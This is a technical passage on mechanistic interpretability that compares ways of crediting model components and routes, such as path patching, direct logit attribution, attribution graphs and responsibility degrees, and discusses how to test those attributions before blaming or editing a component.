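The finest division gives each complete route its own credit. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, do this by removing one route at a time (the name stands for "isolating path effects"). Ordinary patching of the connection from a to b changes b's output, and that change then spreads through everything after b. To confine it to the route a → b → c, their method subtracts a's message from b's input, recomputes b, and passes only the resulting change on to c:

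change in b's output = b(its input − a's message) − b(its input)

The same step repeats at c and continues to the logits. Every component off the route keeps its original input.

This isolates the route but doesn't settle how to divide interactions. In the toy model, removing the route through C lowers Y by 3, as does removing the one through D. Removing the route through E lowers Y by 2.2, and removing only the route through A or only the one through B has no effect. The five route effects sum to 8.2, the same total as the removal effects of A to E, because the method still counts a product twice and gives redundant components no credit.

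There are too many routes to test them all, so Brunello and colleagues search backwards from the logits and extend a partial route only if its effect exceeds a threshold. They assume that a complete route has no larger effect than the partial route it extends. This assumption fails when a component receives two large messages that cancel. The component's effect is then near zero, so the search drops it and misses the two strong routes behind it.

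On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the search recovered 97.5% of the known circuit's components but only 47.6% of its connections. To enter the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which ranks connections, Brunello and colleagues scored each connection by adding up the scores of the routes through it. With counterfactual prompts, the resulting circuits came within 0.02 of the full GPT-2 on a scale where zero is perfect and random selection scores 0.75. On the larger Qwen2.5, they scored 0.57, compared with 0.72 for random selection and 0.01 for a gradient-based method. The researchers suspect that the search found too few connections in Qwen2.5, the deeper model.

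Liu and colleagues' complete path contribution, from November 2026, makes the route credits sum to the total change by using gradients instead of removals. While the input moves from baseline to actual values, the credit of a route is

integral over α of (product of the gradients along the route) × (rate of change of the input at α)

The formula comes from expanding integrated gradients with the chain rule, which produces one term for each route. Summing the terms for all routes through a component gives its conductance, and summing them over a whole cut gives the total change. The five nonzero entries in the first table above are the toy model's route credits. Liu and colleagues note that the formula dates from 2020 work on "influence paths". They add a search for the strongest routes and a proof that the formula is complete at every level of detail.

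They illustrate the method with d = a + b − a·b, where a and b affect d directly and also through their product. If a = 1 and b = 2, then d = 1. The direct routes from a and b get 1 and 2, and the two routes through the product get −1 each, for a total of 1.

In this example, a's two routes cancel exactly, so its overall share is zero even though removing it would raise d from 1 to 2. An auditor who looked only at component shares would conclude that a did nothing. Liu and colleagues found similar cancellation in a network that classifies handwritten digits. One neuron was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the logit for 3, because strong positive and negative routes among its 16,384 routes to that logit nearly canceled. Across the neurons in that layer, the ratio of total activity to net effect was about three times as large when measured on routes as on single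 connections.

The search for strong routes is not yet useful for language models. It found the 100,000 strongest of about 10²⁸ routes in a 12-layer network in 11 minutes on a laptop, but that network had only 128 neurons per layer. For single neurons in GPT-2 small, the gradients between one pair of layers would take 2.5 terabytes to store. Grouping neurons into heads, as in the image transformer, is more practical but makes the search harder to run efficiently.

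### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution, the split described at the beginning, credits each component with what it writes straight to the output. It includes components from every layer without counting anything twice. Each route enters the final sum exactly once, so the connections into that sum form a cut.

The formula for this split in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) ignores the final normalization step. If the analyst instead holds the divisor in that step fixed at its value on the prompt, the contributions sum exactly to the logit, apart from any constant the model adds.

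The price is that U and V get zero, since they write nothing to Y. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists three sources of error for early heads, from least to most severe:

- The normalization step changes the size of every contribution from one generated token to the next, though it hardly affects the ranking at any one token.
- Later heads may amplify what an early head wrote, or cancel it. Cancellation can even give the direct score the opposite sign to the head's real effect.
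- A later MLP may turn an early head's output into something that supports the answer. Such a head looks irrelevant at the point where it writes.

*Through the Looking Glass* measured the consequences in September 2026 on a 12-layer model with GPT-2 small's architecture. Direct attribution gave the later half of the layers about twice as much credit as the earlier half. Yet removing the 16 highest-scoring components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half. The three-point gap is small enough to suggest that late layers get too much credit, although twice the credit need not mean twice as many changed predictions, because a prediction changes only when another token overtakes the top one. Not all of the other models in the study showed this bias.

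The shares also overstate the effect of removing components. When the study removed the top 4, 16 or 64 components together, the answer's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of their summed contributions, because the remaining components changed their outputs in response.

Percentages are also a problem because many contributions are negative. In the same 12-layer model, the contributions against the predicted token were typically 20 times as large as the net total. It took 53 components to reach 90% of the net total, but 23,971 to reach 90% of the total size of all contributions with their signs ignored. Completeness applies only to the signed sum, so percentages of the unsigned total are not shares of the logit.

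### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph applies the same kind of direct split at every step, so one can trace a component's inputs as well as its effect on the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) builds such graphs from learned features instead of heads and neurons. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a trained substitute for the model's MLPs in which only a few features are active on any token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

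For a given prompt, they hold the attention weights and normalization divisors at their actual values. The effect of one feature on another's input is then linear, and an edge of the graph records it:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

An edge's weight covers every direct connection between two features, including those through attention heads, but none that pass through a third feature. The edges into a feature sum to its input before the activation function. The same holds for the output logit, so the graph is complete at each node separately.

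Edges into different nodes divide different quantities, so adding them gives no meaningful total. Crediting an early feature for the output requires following its influence through the whole graph, and the credits again add up across a cut. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) proves that in a linear graph of this kind, the credits of the leaves (the nodes where the graph begins) sum to the activation of the feature under study.

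The transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLPs exactly, so Ameisen and colleagues add an error node at each layer and token position to supply the difference. This makes the graph's activations and logits match the model's. But error nodes have no incoming edges, so credit that reaches one can't be traced further. Suppose the learned features covered everything in the toy model except C. An error node would take C's 1.5, and U's traceable share would fall from 3.7 to 2.2. The shares would still sum to 9.2, so a complete account can include a large unexplained part.

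Two scores measure how much of the graph consists of features. Both divide the absolute value of each edge by the total absolute value of all edges into the same node, so the fractions into every node sum to 1. The weight of a route is the product of the fractions along it.

- The replacement score is the share of total route weight that runs from the prompt's tokens to the logit without starting at an error node.
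- The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node, it takes the fraction of incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, then averages these fractions, giving more weight to nodes that influence the logit more.

The name "completeness score" adds a third meaning to the two discussed at the beginning. A high value guarantees neither of the other two.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion parameters. The best transcoder scored 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement, averaged over 100 prompts. The gap is about what we'd expect if errors accumulate along a route, since explaining 90% of the influence at each of five steps leaves 0.9⁵, or 59%, explained overall. The remaining 38% of route weight starts at error nodes, which isn't the same as 38% of the logit because the scores ignore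 signs.

The graphs also leave out how the model computes its attention weights. Ameisen and colleagues gave their model the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and had it complete an acronym that already began with N. The graph traced the answer "DAG" to the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", while "National" had little influence. The researchers suspect that "National" matters mainly by changing the attention weights, which the method takes as given. Relevance patching has the same limitation.

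Full graphs can have millions of edges, so researchers usually prune them before interpreting them. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behavior the graph explains. The visible edges into a feature then no longer sum to its input, so readers shouldn't treat their sizes as percentages.

### Passing credit backwards

UNPACK, the method in *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026), starts from direct logit attribution and passes the credit upstream. At an MLP, it divides the credit among neurons according to how far each pushed the output in the relevant direction, then divides each neuron's credit among the earlier components that supplied its input. At an attention head, it divides the credit among the token positions that the head reads from, then sends equal parts back through the head's queries, keys and values. The process repeats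 until all the credit reaches the token embeddings.

Dividing credit in proportion to contributions can produce very large shares when the contributions nearly cancel. If one earlier component supplies +10 and another supplies −9.9, their sum is 0.1, and dividing each contribution by that sum turns one unit of credit into +100 for the first and −99 for the second. UNPACK stops the divisor from getting this small, which keeps the shares at a reasonable size, but the credit passed upstream no longer sums exactly to the credit that arrived.

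Because UNPACK also follows queries and keys, it can trace what influences where a head attends. Across 100 prompts for the Mary-and-John task, the S-inhibition heads were typically the top-ranked source for the name-movers' queries in GPT-2 small. This agrees with the circuit researchers established by patching in 2022.

However, components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, whether or not it contained the task. When Chen, Plaat and van Stein compared the prompts with matched ones that lacked the task, components of the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the relevant sources 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the matched prompts, while first-layer components appeared almost as often. UNPACK works on a single prompt without a baseline, so it also credits whatever the model does on every prompt. An auditor who wants to know why this prompt produced the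 unwanted answer would have to make the same comparison.

Components can also be pieces of the weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix of a small language model into simple subcomponents and draw graphs of how these affect one another. An ordinary gradient from one subcomponent to a much later one would include every indirect route between them, so the same influence would appear again on the edges along those routes. To avoid this, they stop the gradient at intermediate subcomponents, so each edge records only a direct effect.

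One example is the prompt "< u , v", which the model continues with ">" with a probability of 0.547. The two subcomponents with the largest direct attributions are in the MLPs of layers 2 and 3, and the graph shows the earlier one acting both directly and through layer 3. Removing each one alone lowers the probability to 0.243 and 0.158. These two drops sum to 0.693, which is more than the entire probability, but removing both subcomponents together lowers it by only 0.501.

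The choice of score explains this result, which resembles the double counting expected from a chain. Measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the two effects add up almost exactly. The separate drops are 1.32 and 1.86, which sum to 3.19, and the joint drop is 3.22.

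## Testing an attribution before relying on it

A list of shares can look reasonable and still be wrong, so an auditor should test it before blaming or editing a component. The six checks below are ordered roughly from least to most computation.

### The sum against the total change

This check compares the sum of the shares with the total change. It takes at most two runs beyond those that produced the shares, one with every component at its actual value and one with every component at baseline. A mismatch can mean that an integral used too few steps, that some information bypasses the listed components, or that the list pools several layers. In the toy model, the Shapley shares pass because they sum to the total change of 9.2. The removal effects fail with a sum of 8.2, as do the restoration effects with 10.2 and the pooled path shares of all seven components with 18.4.

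Passing the sum check proves little, because an analyst can make any scores with a nonzero sum pass by multiplying them by the total change and dividing by their sum. Rescaling the removal effects this way gives C and D 3.37 each, E 2.47, and A and B zero. Arbitrary scores can pass too. If the five components are scored 1 to 5 in alphabetical order, rescaling gives 0.61, 1.23, 1.84, 2.45 and 3.07, which also sum to 9.2. The check is therefore informative only for raw scores. An analyst who does rescale should choose the factor on one prompt and test whether scores multiplied by that same factor still sum to the total change on others.

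If a method guarantees that the contributions add up to the right total, checking the sum mostly finds programming errors. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces learned features in the image generator FLUX.1, runs this check on a simplified copy of the model. An attribution graph can be consistent with the copy and still mispredict the original, so *DifFRACT* also removes single features from the original model and measures how much other features change.

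### What complete shares leave open

Even when the shares add up to the right total for good reasons, some questions cannot be answered from them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used Shapley-based method. "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of single-input functions, each input's share depends only on that input's function.

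A complete attribution doesn't determine how the output will respond to a small change in an input. In a model with one input, completeness forces the input's share to equal the output at the actual value minus the output at baseline, regardless of the outputs in between. Suppose the input goes from 0 to 6. One function rises from 0 to 4 and stays there. Another rises from 0 to 5, then falls, and is passing through 4 when the input reaches 6. The share is 4 in both cases, but raising the input slightly above 6 lowers only the second function's output. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

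The theorems make two assumptions:

- The input can vary around its actual value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range that the user wants to know about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior inside that range with a simple piecewise-linear function outside it. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.

Under these assumptions, any share is compatible with any model behavior near the input's actual value, so a user who knows only the share can't tell whether increasing the input would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for a test that uses only the share, the probability of detecting a real effect and the probability of correctly reporting no effect sum to at most 1 in the worst case over models, which is no better than a coin toss.

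Bilodeau and colleagues found poor results on average as well as in the worst case. For a simple family of one-input models with a random coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear share disagrees with the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained networks on eight datasets and tested whether attributions could show which direction to move an input and whether the output was sensitive to it. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method worked well on images.

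One recommended approach is to define the question precisely and then run the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, if the question is whether ten pixels of a watermark affect a prediction, and the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a real effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so this approach can't replace attribution in general.

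The theorems concern inputs, but one can treat a layer's activations as the inputs and the rest of the network as the model. If the layer and its bypass connections form a cut, Shapley values and integrated gradients are complete and linear for this shorter model. The theorems then apply to small changes, such as turning a feature up by 10%. They don't cover moving a component all the way to its baseline, which lies outside that range. Complete shares don't reliably give the effect of that move either (A's Shapley value is 2, but its removal effect is 0). For a single component, the effect can be measured with one run in which the component is set to its baseline.

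### Joint removal of the top components

The next check is to remove the highest-scoring components together and compare the drop in Y with the sum of their scores. Each set of components takes one run. The table shows several sets from the toy model.

| Removed together | Sum of removal effects | Sum of Shapley values | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, D, E | 8.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| A, B | 0 | 4 | 4 |
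| A, E | 2.2 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| A, C, E | 5.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| All five | 8.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

C, D and E have the largest removal effects, and the check shows that those effects count the same 3 twice. If the analyst picks the top set by removal effect, the check can't show that A and B are redundant, because both score zero and are left out. The set {A, C, E} passes perfectly on removal effects even though A has a substitute, B, and C has a necessary partner, D, because neither B nor D is in the set. A few sets chosen at random or by another method are worth adding.

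The discrepancy can be large in a real model. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines three connections in GPT-2 on the Mary-and-John task: from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to a head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is puzzling because the connections form a single chain, so cutting one link should do about as much damage as cutting two. Some of the damage from the single cuts may not show up in accuracy.

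### The gap between removal and restoration

In the toy model, subtracting each component's restoration effect from its removal effect gives −4 for A and B, 3 for C and D, and 0 for E. The sign of the difference helps distinguish what Chen and colleagues call OR pairs from AND pairs. The check misses a backup that stays at zero until something fails, as well as the odd-number function of three components, where every difference is zero.

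A further test uses the same measurements, averaging each component's removal and restoration effects and checking whether the averages sum to the total change. If they don't, some interaction involves three or more components. Removal gives each member of an interacting pair the pair's whole dividend and restoration gives it none, so when no interaction involves more than two components, each average equals the component's Shapley value, and Shapley values sum to the total change. In the toy model the averages sum to 9.2, the correct total. For the odd-number function they sum to 3 instead of 1, which reveals the problem that the gaps did not show.

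The test can still miss larger interactions if they have opposite signs and cancel. In a transformer, it also gives a clear result only on a single cut, because restoring a late component restores what earlier components contributed to it.

### A changed baseline and component list

Repeating the analysis with another baseline and with a coarser or finer list of components shows which conclusions depend on those choices. It won't reveal an error that all versions of the analysis share.

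The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a competition built on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, gives an idea of how much the baseline matters. It scored circuits by their faithfulness, the share of the total change that remains when only the circuit is kept:

faithfulness = [Y(circuit) − Y(∅)] / [Y(N) − Y(∅)]

The main error measure averages the distance between faithfulness and 1 over circuits of different sizes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, edge attribution patching had an error of 0.03 with baseline values from counterfactual prompts, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal ablation. The test used counterfactual prompts, so part of the difference comes from scoring the connections with one baseline and testing them with another.

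A second measure in the competition gives higher scores for higher faithfulness, without limit. Several entries scored above 2, so their circuits favored the right answer far more strongly than the full model did. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that work against the answer. The distance from 1 is a better measure for an auditor who wants to explain what the model did. Arad and colleagues suggest it for undesirable behavior.

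Measured faithfulness also depends on how the test is run. Wang and colleagues' circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's score when every head outside it is set to its mean value. When a later retest ablated connections instead of whole heads, the same circuit recovered about 150%. The 87% figure also depended on computing the means from only about four prompts, and larger samples raised it. Scores varied enormously around the average, with some individual prompts above 10,000%. Another circuit, for recalling which sport an athlete plays, worked when the rest of the model was set to its mean values, but its accuracy fell to zero when values from other prompts were used instead.

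Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in their circuits for copying. Average accuracy was between 42% and 96%, depending on the model, with resampled values outside the circuit, and between 14% and 68% with mean values.

Changing the component list can alter the conclusion as well as the numbers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extracted circuits from five models in the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples, but they were also nearly the same for unrelated tasks, consisting largely of the same MLPs. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples. An auditor who lists only whole components and blames an MLP for an output might therefore be blaming a component that the model needs for almost everything.

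### Predicting held-out removals

A more demanding test is to predict the effects of removals that were not used to compute the scores. The analyst picks random sets of components to remove, predicts the output after each removal by adding up the scores of the remaining components, then runs the model and correlates the predictions with the actual outputs. *TRAK* (2023) uses the same idea for data attribution, with random subsets of the training examples.

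Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, applied the test to image classifiers. Their method, COAR, fits a linear regression to the results of many random removals and uses each component's coefficient as its score. In a network with 22,720 filters, they set a random 5% to zero. COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual outputs, compared with 0.34 for predictions based on removing one filter at a time. Conductance, which is complete for a whole layer, had a low correlation in all three networks tested.

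The comparison favors COAR, because it was fitted to 100,000 removals per image of the same kind used in the test. Conductance divides a different quantity, the change from a baseline input, so its shares need not predict the effect of zeroing a filter's weights. The result is still a reason not to use complete shares to forecast the effects of removals. COAR also kept its advantage when the removals differed from those used to fit it. In a smaller network, its correlation fell only from 0.74 to 0.68 when Shah and colleagues removed 15% of the filters instead of the 10% used for fitting.

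The scores that best predict the effects of removals may not add up to the full amount being divided. Suppose each component of the toy model has a 5% chance of removal. The best linear scores are then 0.2 each for A and B, because A matters only in the 5% of cases where B is gone. C and D get 2.85 each and E gets 2.2. These scores sum to 8.3 instead of 9.2. Removing so few components also barely tests redundancy, since A and B are both removed in only one run in 400. An auditor should therefore include some runs that remove more components and some that remove suspected backups together.

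Correlation ignores scale, so reporting the size of the errors is useful too. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines a faithful attribution as one that predicts the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance, in a model whose training covered the states those interventions produce. Zeroing parts of an ordinary network doesn't meet the training condition.

If the scores come from gradients, it makes sense to compare a few with exact effects before starting a large test. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.36 between the two across attention heads under one implementation. The 20 heads with the highest estimates accounted for 48% of the effect of the true top 20. The paper treats the estimates as a screen rather than a measurement.

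### Fresh prompts

Finally, the auditor should repeat the whole analysis on new prompts of the same kind, to catch scores that reflect the particular sample. For example, Chen, Jin and colleagues found that changing only the names in the Mary-and-John sentences, which shouldn't matter, changed which connections edge attribution patching selected.

One team in the 2025 shared task used this instability to select connections. It repeatedly resampled the training prompts and discarded connections whose scores had an unstable sign, positive in some samples and negative in others. Together with two other changes to how the team selected connections, this gave some of the lowest errors in the competition. It did badly in one case, with an error of 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.14 for a standard gradient method. Another team averaged the scores from four methods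 and got an error of 0.04 on multiple-choice questions in Qwen 2.5, where the individual gradient methods had errors of 0.05 to 0.08.

Rerunning the attribution on a second sample won't reveal a mixture of mechanisms if both samples contain the same mixture. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual procedure looks for one circuit that preserves behavior over a whole dataset, so it can't show that the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts. Splitting the prompts by type may reveal this. In the retest of Wang and colleagues' circuit, for example, sentences with one order of names scored systematically higher than sentences with the other.

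### Many circuits for one behavior

Even a careful rerun may produce a different list that is just as good. In the toy model, {A, C, D, E} and {B, C, D, E} both give the full 9.2. If the score records only whether Y is above 5, {A, E} and {B, C, D} both pass, at 6.2 and 7, so two circuits with no component in common both produce the unwanted answer.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, from May 2026, reports something similar in GPT-2. Chen, Jin and colleagues searched for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. On the Mary-and-John task, they found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each with 100% accuracy when everything else was set to zero. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either. Across 20 searches, 7,382 connections appeared at least once, but only 11 appeared every time. The same pattern held for eight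 other tasks and, to varying degrees, for three other search methods. The paper concludes that several distinct mechanisms, each able to do the task, are active in the intact model.

I doubt the evidence shows that the second circuit works independently. If it did, the full model should still succeed after the first circuit is removed. Instead, accuracy falls to 46%, about chance, even though 93% of the second circuit's connections are still in place. The 11 connections that all the searches share also reach over 90% accuracy by themselves, so they look much like a common core.

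The paper's smallest circuit, the chain of three connections described above, raises a similar doubt. It gets 86.7% of sentences right by itself, and it runs through a head that Wang and colleagues had classified as a negative name-mover. With everything else set to zero, the head receives no input that would direct its attention to particular positions, so it presumably attends to all positions equally and lowers the score of every name in the sentence. The repeated name occurs twice, so its score falls more, which leaves the correct name ahead. If this is the explanation, the circuit solves the task by a route that the intact model may not use.

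In June 2026 Bayat Makou and colleagues argued that such differences need not reflect separate mechanisms. They had searched for circuits separately on rare and common words, repeating each search three times with new prompts. On average, two circuits from the same model shared between 37% and 79% of their combined connections. Connections specific to one group of words helped the other groups 81% to 97% as much, whereas separate mechanisms should help mainly with their own group. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five test conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

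Their tests can detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table, depending on the first token. In the six models where separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

A further experiment, which swapped internal states between prompts with rare and common words, is less convincing. The swaps transferred the answer at least 94% of the time in the four larger models, but they worked best in late layers, where the state may already contain the answer regardless of how the model arrived at it.

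The two papers, which share an author, disagree about whether repeated searches find a common core, partly because one defines a core more strictly than the other. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* counts connections that appear in all 20 searches. When Bayat Makou and colleagues required a connection to appear in all five conditions, their core also recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy in the largest model.

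How much the circuits differ also depends on what the search tries to preserve. With one of the methods in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when the goal was to answer the task correctly, and by 34% when it was to match the model's whole output distribution. The same is true of the toy model, where a yes-or-no score allows circuits that the full score rules out.

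Hanna and colleagues argued in 2024 that comparing circuits by their overlap is no substitute for testing what they do. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the connections found in most of them. They also suggest removing multiple circuits to find out whether a model runs several mechanisms side by side, which remains an open question.

The number of equally good explanations may also depend on the model's confidence in its answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. When confidence was low, there were often alternative sets of neurons that were each enough to produce the answer. This was less common when confidence was high. If an unwanted answer only narrowly beat the alternatives, an auditor should therefore expect to find several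 equally good explanations.

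## Deciding which component to blame or edit

After testing an attribution, an auditor usually wants to name the components responsible for the unwanted answer or edit the model so that it stops giving that answer. The component that ranks highest for one purpose can be a poor choice for the other, because responsibility concerns a past run, while the success of an edit depends on how the changed model will behave.

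### Four rankings of five components

The toy model gives its unwanted answer when Y is above 5, and Y is 9.2 on the prompt under audit. Suppose an auditor scores components A to E under four schemes and, for each scheme, sets the two highest-scoring components to zero.

| Scheme | A | B | C | D | E | Highest score | Top two | Y without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2.2 | C and D | C, D | 6.2 |
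| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | E | E, A (or B) | 7.0 |
| Straight path | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | A | A, E | 7.0 |
| Restoration effect | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | A and B | A, B | 5.2 |

The schemes disagree about which component to blame, and all four edits fail. Only two of the ten possible pairs work. Removing either C and E or D and E brings Y down to 4.0, but no scheme ranks either pair at the top. Removing a single component is never enough, since removing C or D alone, the best choices, still leaves Y at 6.2.

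Completeness doesn't help choose an edit here. The Shapley and path shares both sum to 9.2, yet they lead to the two least effective edits in the table. The restoration effects, which don't sum to 9.2, lead to the edit that comes closest to working, but only because of the numbers in this example.

The auditor could also edit upstream. Removing U silences C and E and brings Y to 4.0, and removing V silences A, B and D and brings Y to 2.2. Either edit stops the unwanted answer. On this prompt, removing U is equivalent to removing C and E, because U drives only those two. In a real model, an upstream component usually feeds many others, including some that the auditor hasn't listed, and removing it disturbs all of them. Removing V already has this problem here, because it silences A and B, which aren't in any of the successful pairs.

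### Why a share of past credit doesn't forecast an edit

The dividends from the Shapley calculation, which separate joint effects from individual ones, explain the failures. When an auditor removes several components, Y falls by the sum of the dividends of all sets that contain at least one of them.

Those dividends were 4 each for A and B, −4 for the pair {A, B}, 3 for {C, D} and 2.2 for E. Removing C and D lowers Y by only 3, because they belong to the same product and removing either one already eliminates its whole contribution. Removing C and E lowers Y by 3 + 2.2 = 5.2. Removing A and E lowers it by 4 − 4 + 2.2 = 2.2, because B alone still reaches the ceiling.

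C's Shapley share of 1.5 understates what an edit to C would do. Removal effects correctly predict the result of each single edit, but not of editing C and D together, because a ranked list of removal effects doesn't record that C and D depend on each other.

A simple remedy is to recompute the removal effects after each removal. Once C is gone, D's effect drops from 3 to 0 and E's is still 2.2, so the auditor removes E next, which brings Y to 4.0. If the auditor instead starts with A, the top component on the straight path, B's effect rises to 4 and becomes the largest. Removing B leaves Y at 5.2, so the auditor has to remove a third component.

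Recomputing takes one run per remaining component at every step. If it stalls on redundant components, the auditor has to test pairs.

### Minimal sufficient edits and degrees of responsibility

A sufficient edit is a set of components whose removal stops the unwanted answer. It is minimal if no smaller set inside it also stops the answer. The toy model has five minimal sufficient edits among components A to E: {C, E}, {D, E}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, E}. Every component belongs to at least one of these edits, so an auditor can't dismiss any as irrelevant, but only C, D and E belong to an edit with just two components.

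Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn a similar idea into a number. They count the fewest other changes, k, after which the outcome would depend on the component in question. Those changes must leave the outcome in place while the component keeps its actual value. Then

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

and a component that isn't a cause at all gets zero. Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote matters, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

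In the toy model, the outcome is that Y is above 5, and each component can take either its actual value or zero. C becomes decisive after one other change, setting E to zero. Y is then 7.0, so the unwanted answer remains, but setting C to zero as well lowers Y to 4.0. C's degree is therefore 1/2, and so is D's by the same argument. E's degree is also 1/2, because E becomes decisive once C is set to zero.

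Two other components must be set to zero before removing A lowers Y enough. With only B at zero, removing A leaves Y at 5.2, which is still too high. With B and E both at zero, removing A lowers Y from 7.0 to 3.0. A's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/3, the same as B's.

These degrees sum to 2⅙ and are not meant to sum to 1, so an auditor shouldn't report them as percentages. The eleven voters' degrees sum to 11/6, and in the 6–5 election the six winning voters' degrees sum to 6. If removing components never raises Y, as here, a component's degree is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient edit that contains it. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree to measure fault tolerance. An auditor can likewise infer from a low degree that no small edit that relies on that component will work.

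Like Shapley values, the degree depends on which components are listed. If the auditor adds U and V, each gets a degree of 1, and the degrees of A and B rise from 1/3 to 1/2. A's degree rises because a single change to V now switches off both B and D. With A held at 6, Y is then 6.2, and removing A lowers it to 2.2.

The degree can distinguish a component that acted from one in reserve. In the version of the toy model in which B is only in reserve, holding B at 0 doesn't count as a change, because 0 is its actual value. A therefore needs only one other change and gets 1/2, while B gets zero. Chockler and Halpern treat the two rock-throwers in the same way, but they note that one might reject the case in which Billy throws accurately and still misses. Without that case, Suzy's degree falls from 1 to 1/2. An auditor similarly has to decide whether to count a state that the model would never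 produce by itself.

People's judgments of responsibility seem to roughly match Chockler and Halpern's measure. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which participants judged the responsibility of members of a group that had to count triangles. The measure predicted these judgments better than a simple test of whether the outcome would have changed without the person. This supports using the measure to communicate responsibility, though not to choose edits.

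Chockler and Halpern reserve the word "blame" for the responsibility an agent should have expected before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows which. The one with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have none, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Attention heads have no such expectations, so blame in this sense fits the people who trained or released the model better than any of its parts.

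The degree is also hard to compute. Chockler and Halpern show that the problem is NP-hard even when every variable has only two values. For a model with hundreds of components, an auditor would have to settle for the smallest edit a search finds, which gives a lower bound on the degree.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

The best-known evidence that the best component to edit can differ from the one attribution identifies comes from work on factual knowledge. Researchers had located facts with causal tracing, a form of restoration. It adds random noise to the tokens that name a subject, such as "Paris", so that the model no longer recalls the fact. It then restores some internal values from the clean run and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. Researchers used these results to choose the default layers for editing methods such as ROME, which rewrites a fact by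 changing the weights of one MLP.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether the layer where tracing finds a fact is also the best layer to edit. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and used ROME to replace each one with a false alternative at several layers. At layer 6, the default, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effects raised this to only 94.8%.

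The low correlation at layer 6 is weaker evidence than it looks, because ROME's average success there was 99%, which leaves little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing effects never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. They explained the most when the researchers trained the model to give the correct answer despite the noise, a goal that closely resembles tracing.

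Hase and colleagues conclude that where a run carries information about the fact, which tracing measures, is a different question from where an edit would have the desired effect. Information accumulates in the residual stream over many layers, so an edit at one layer can apparently override what other layers contributed.

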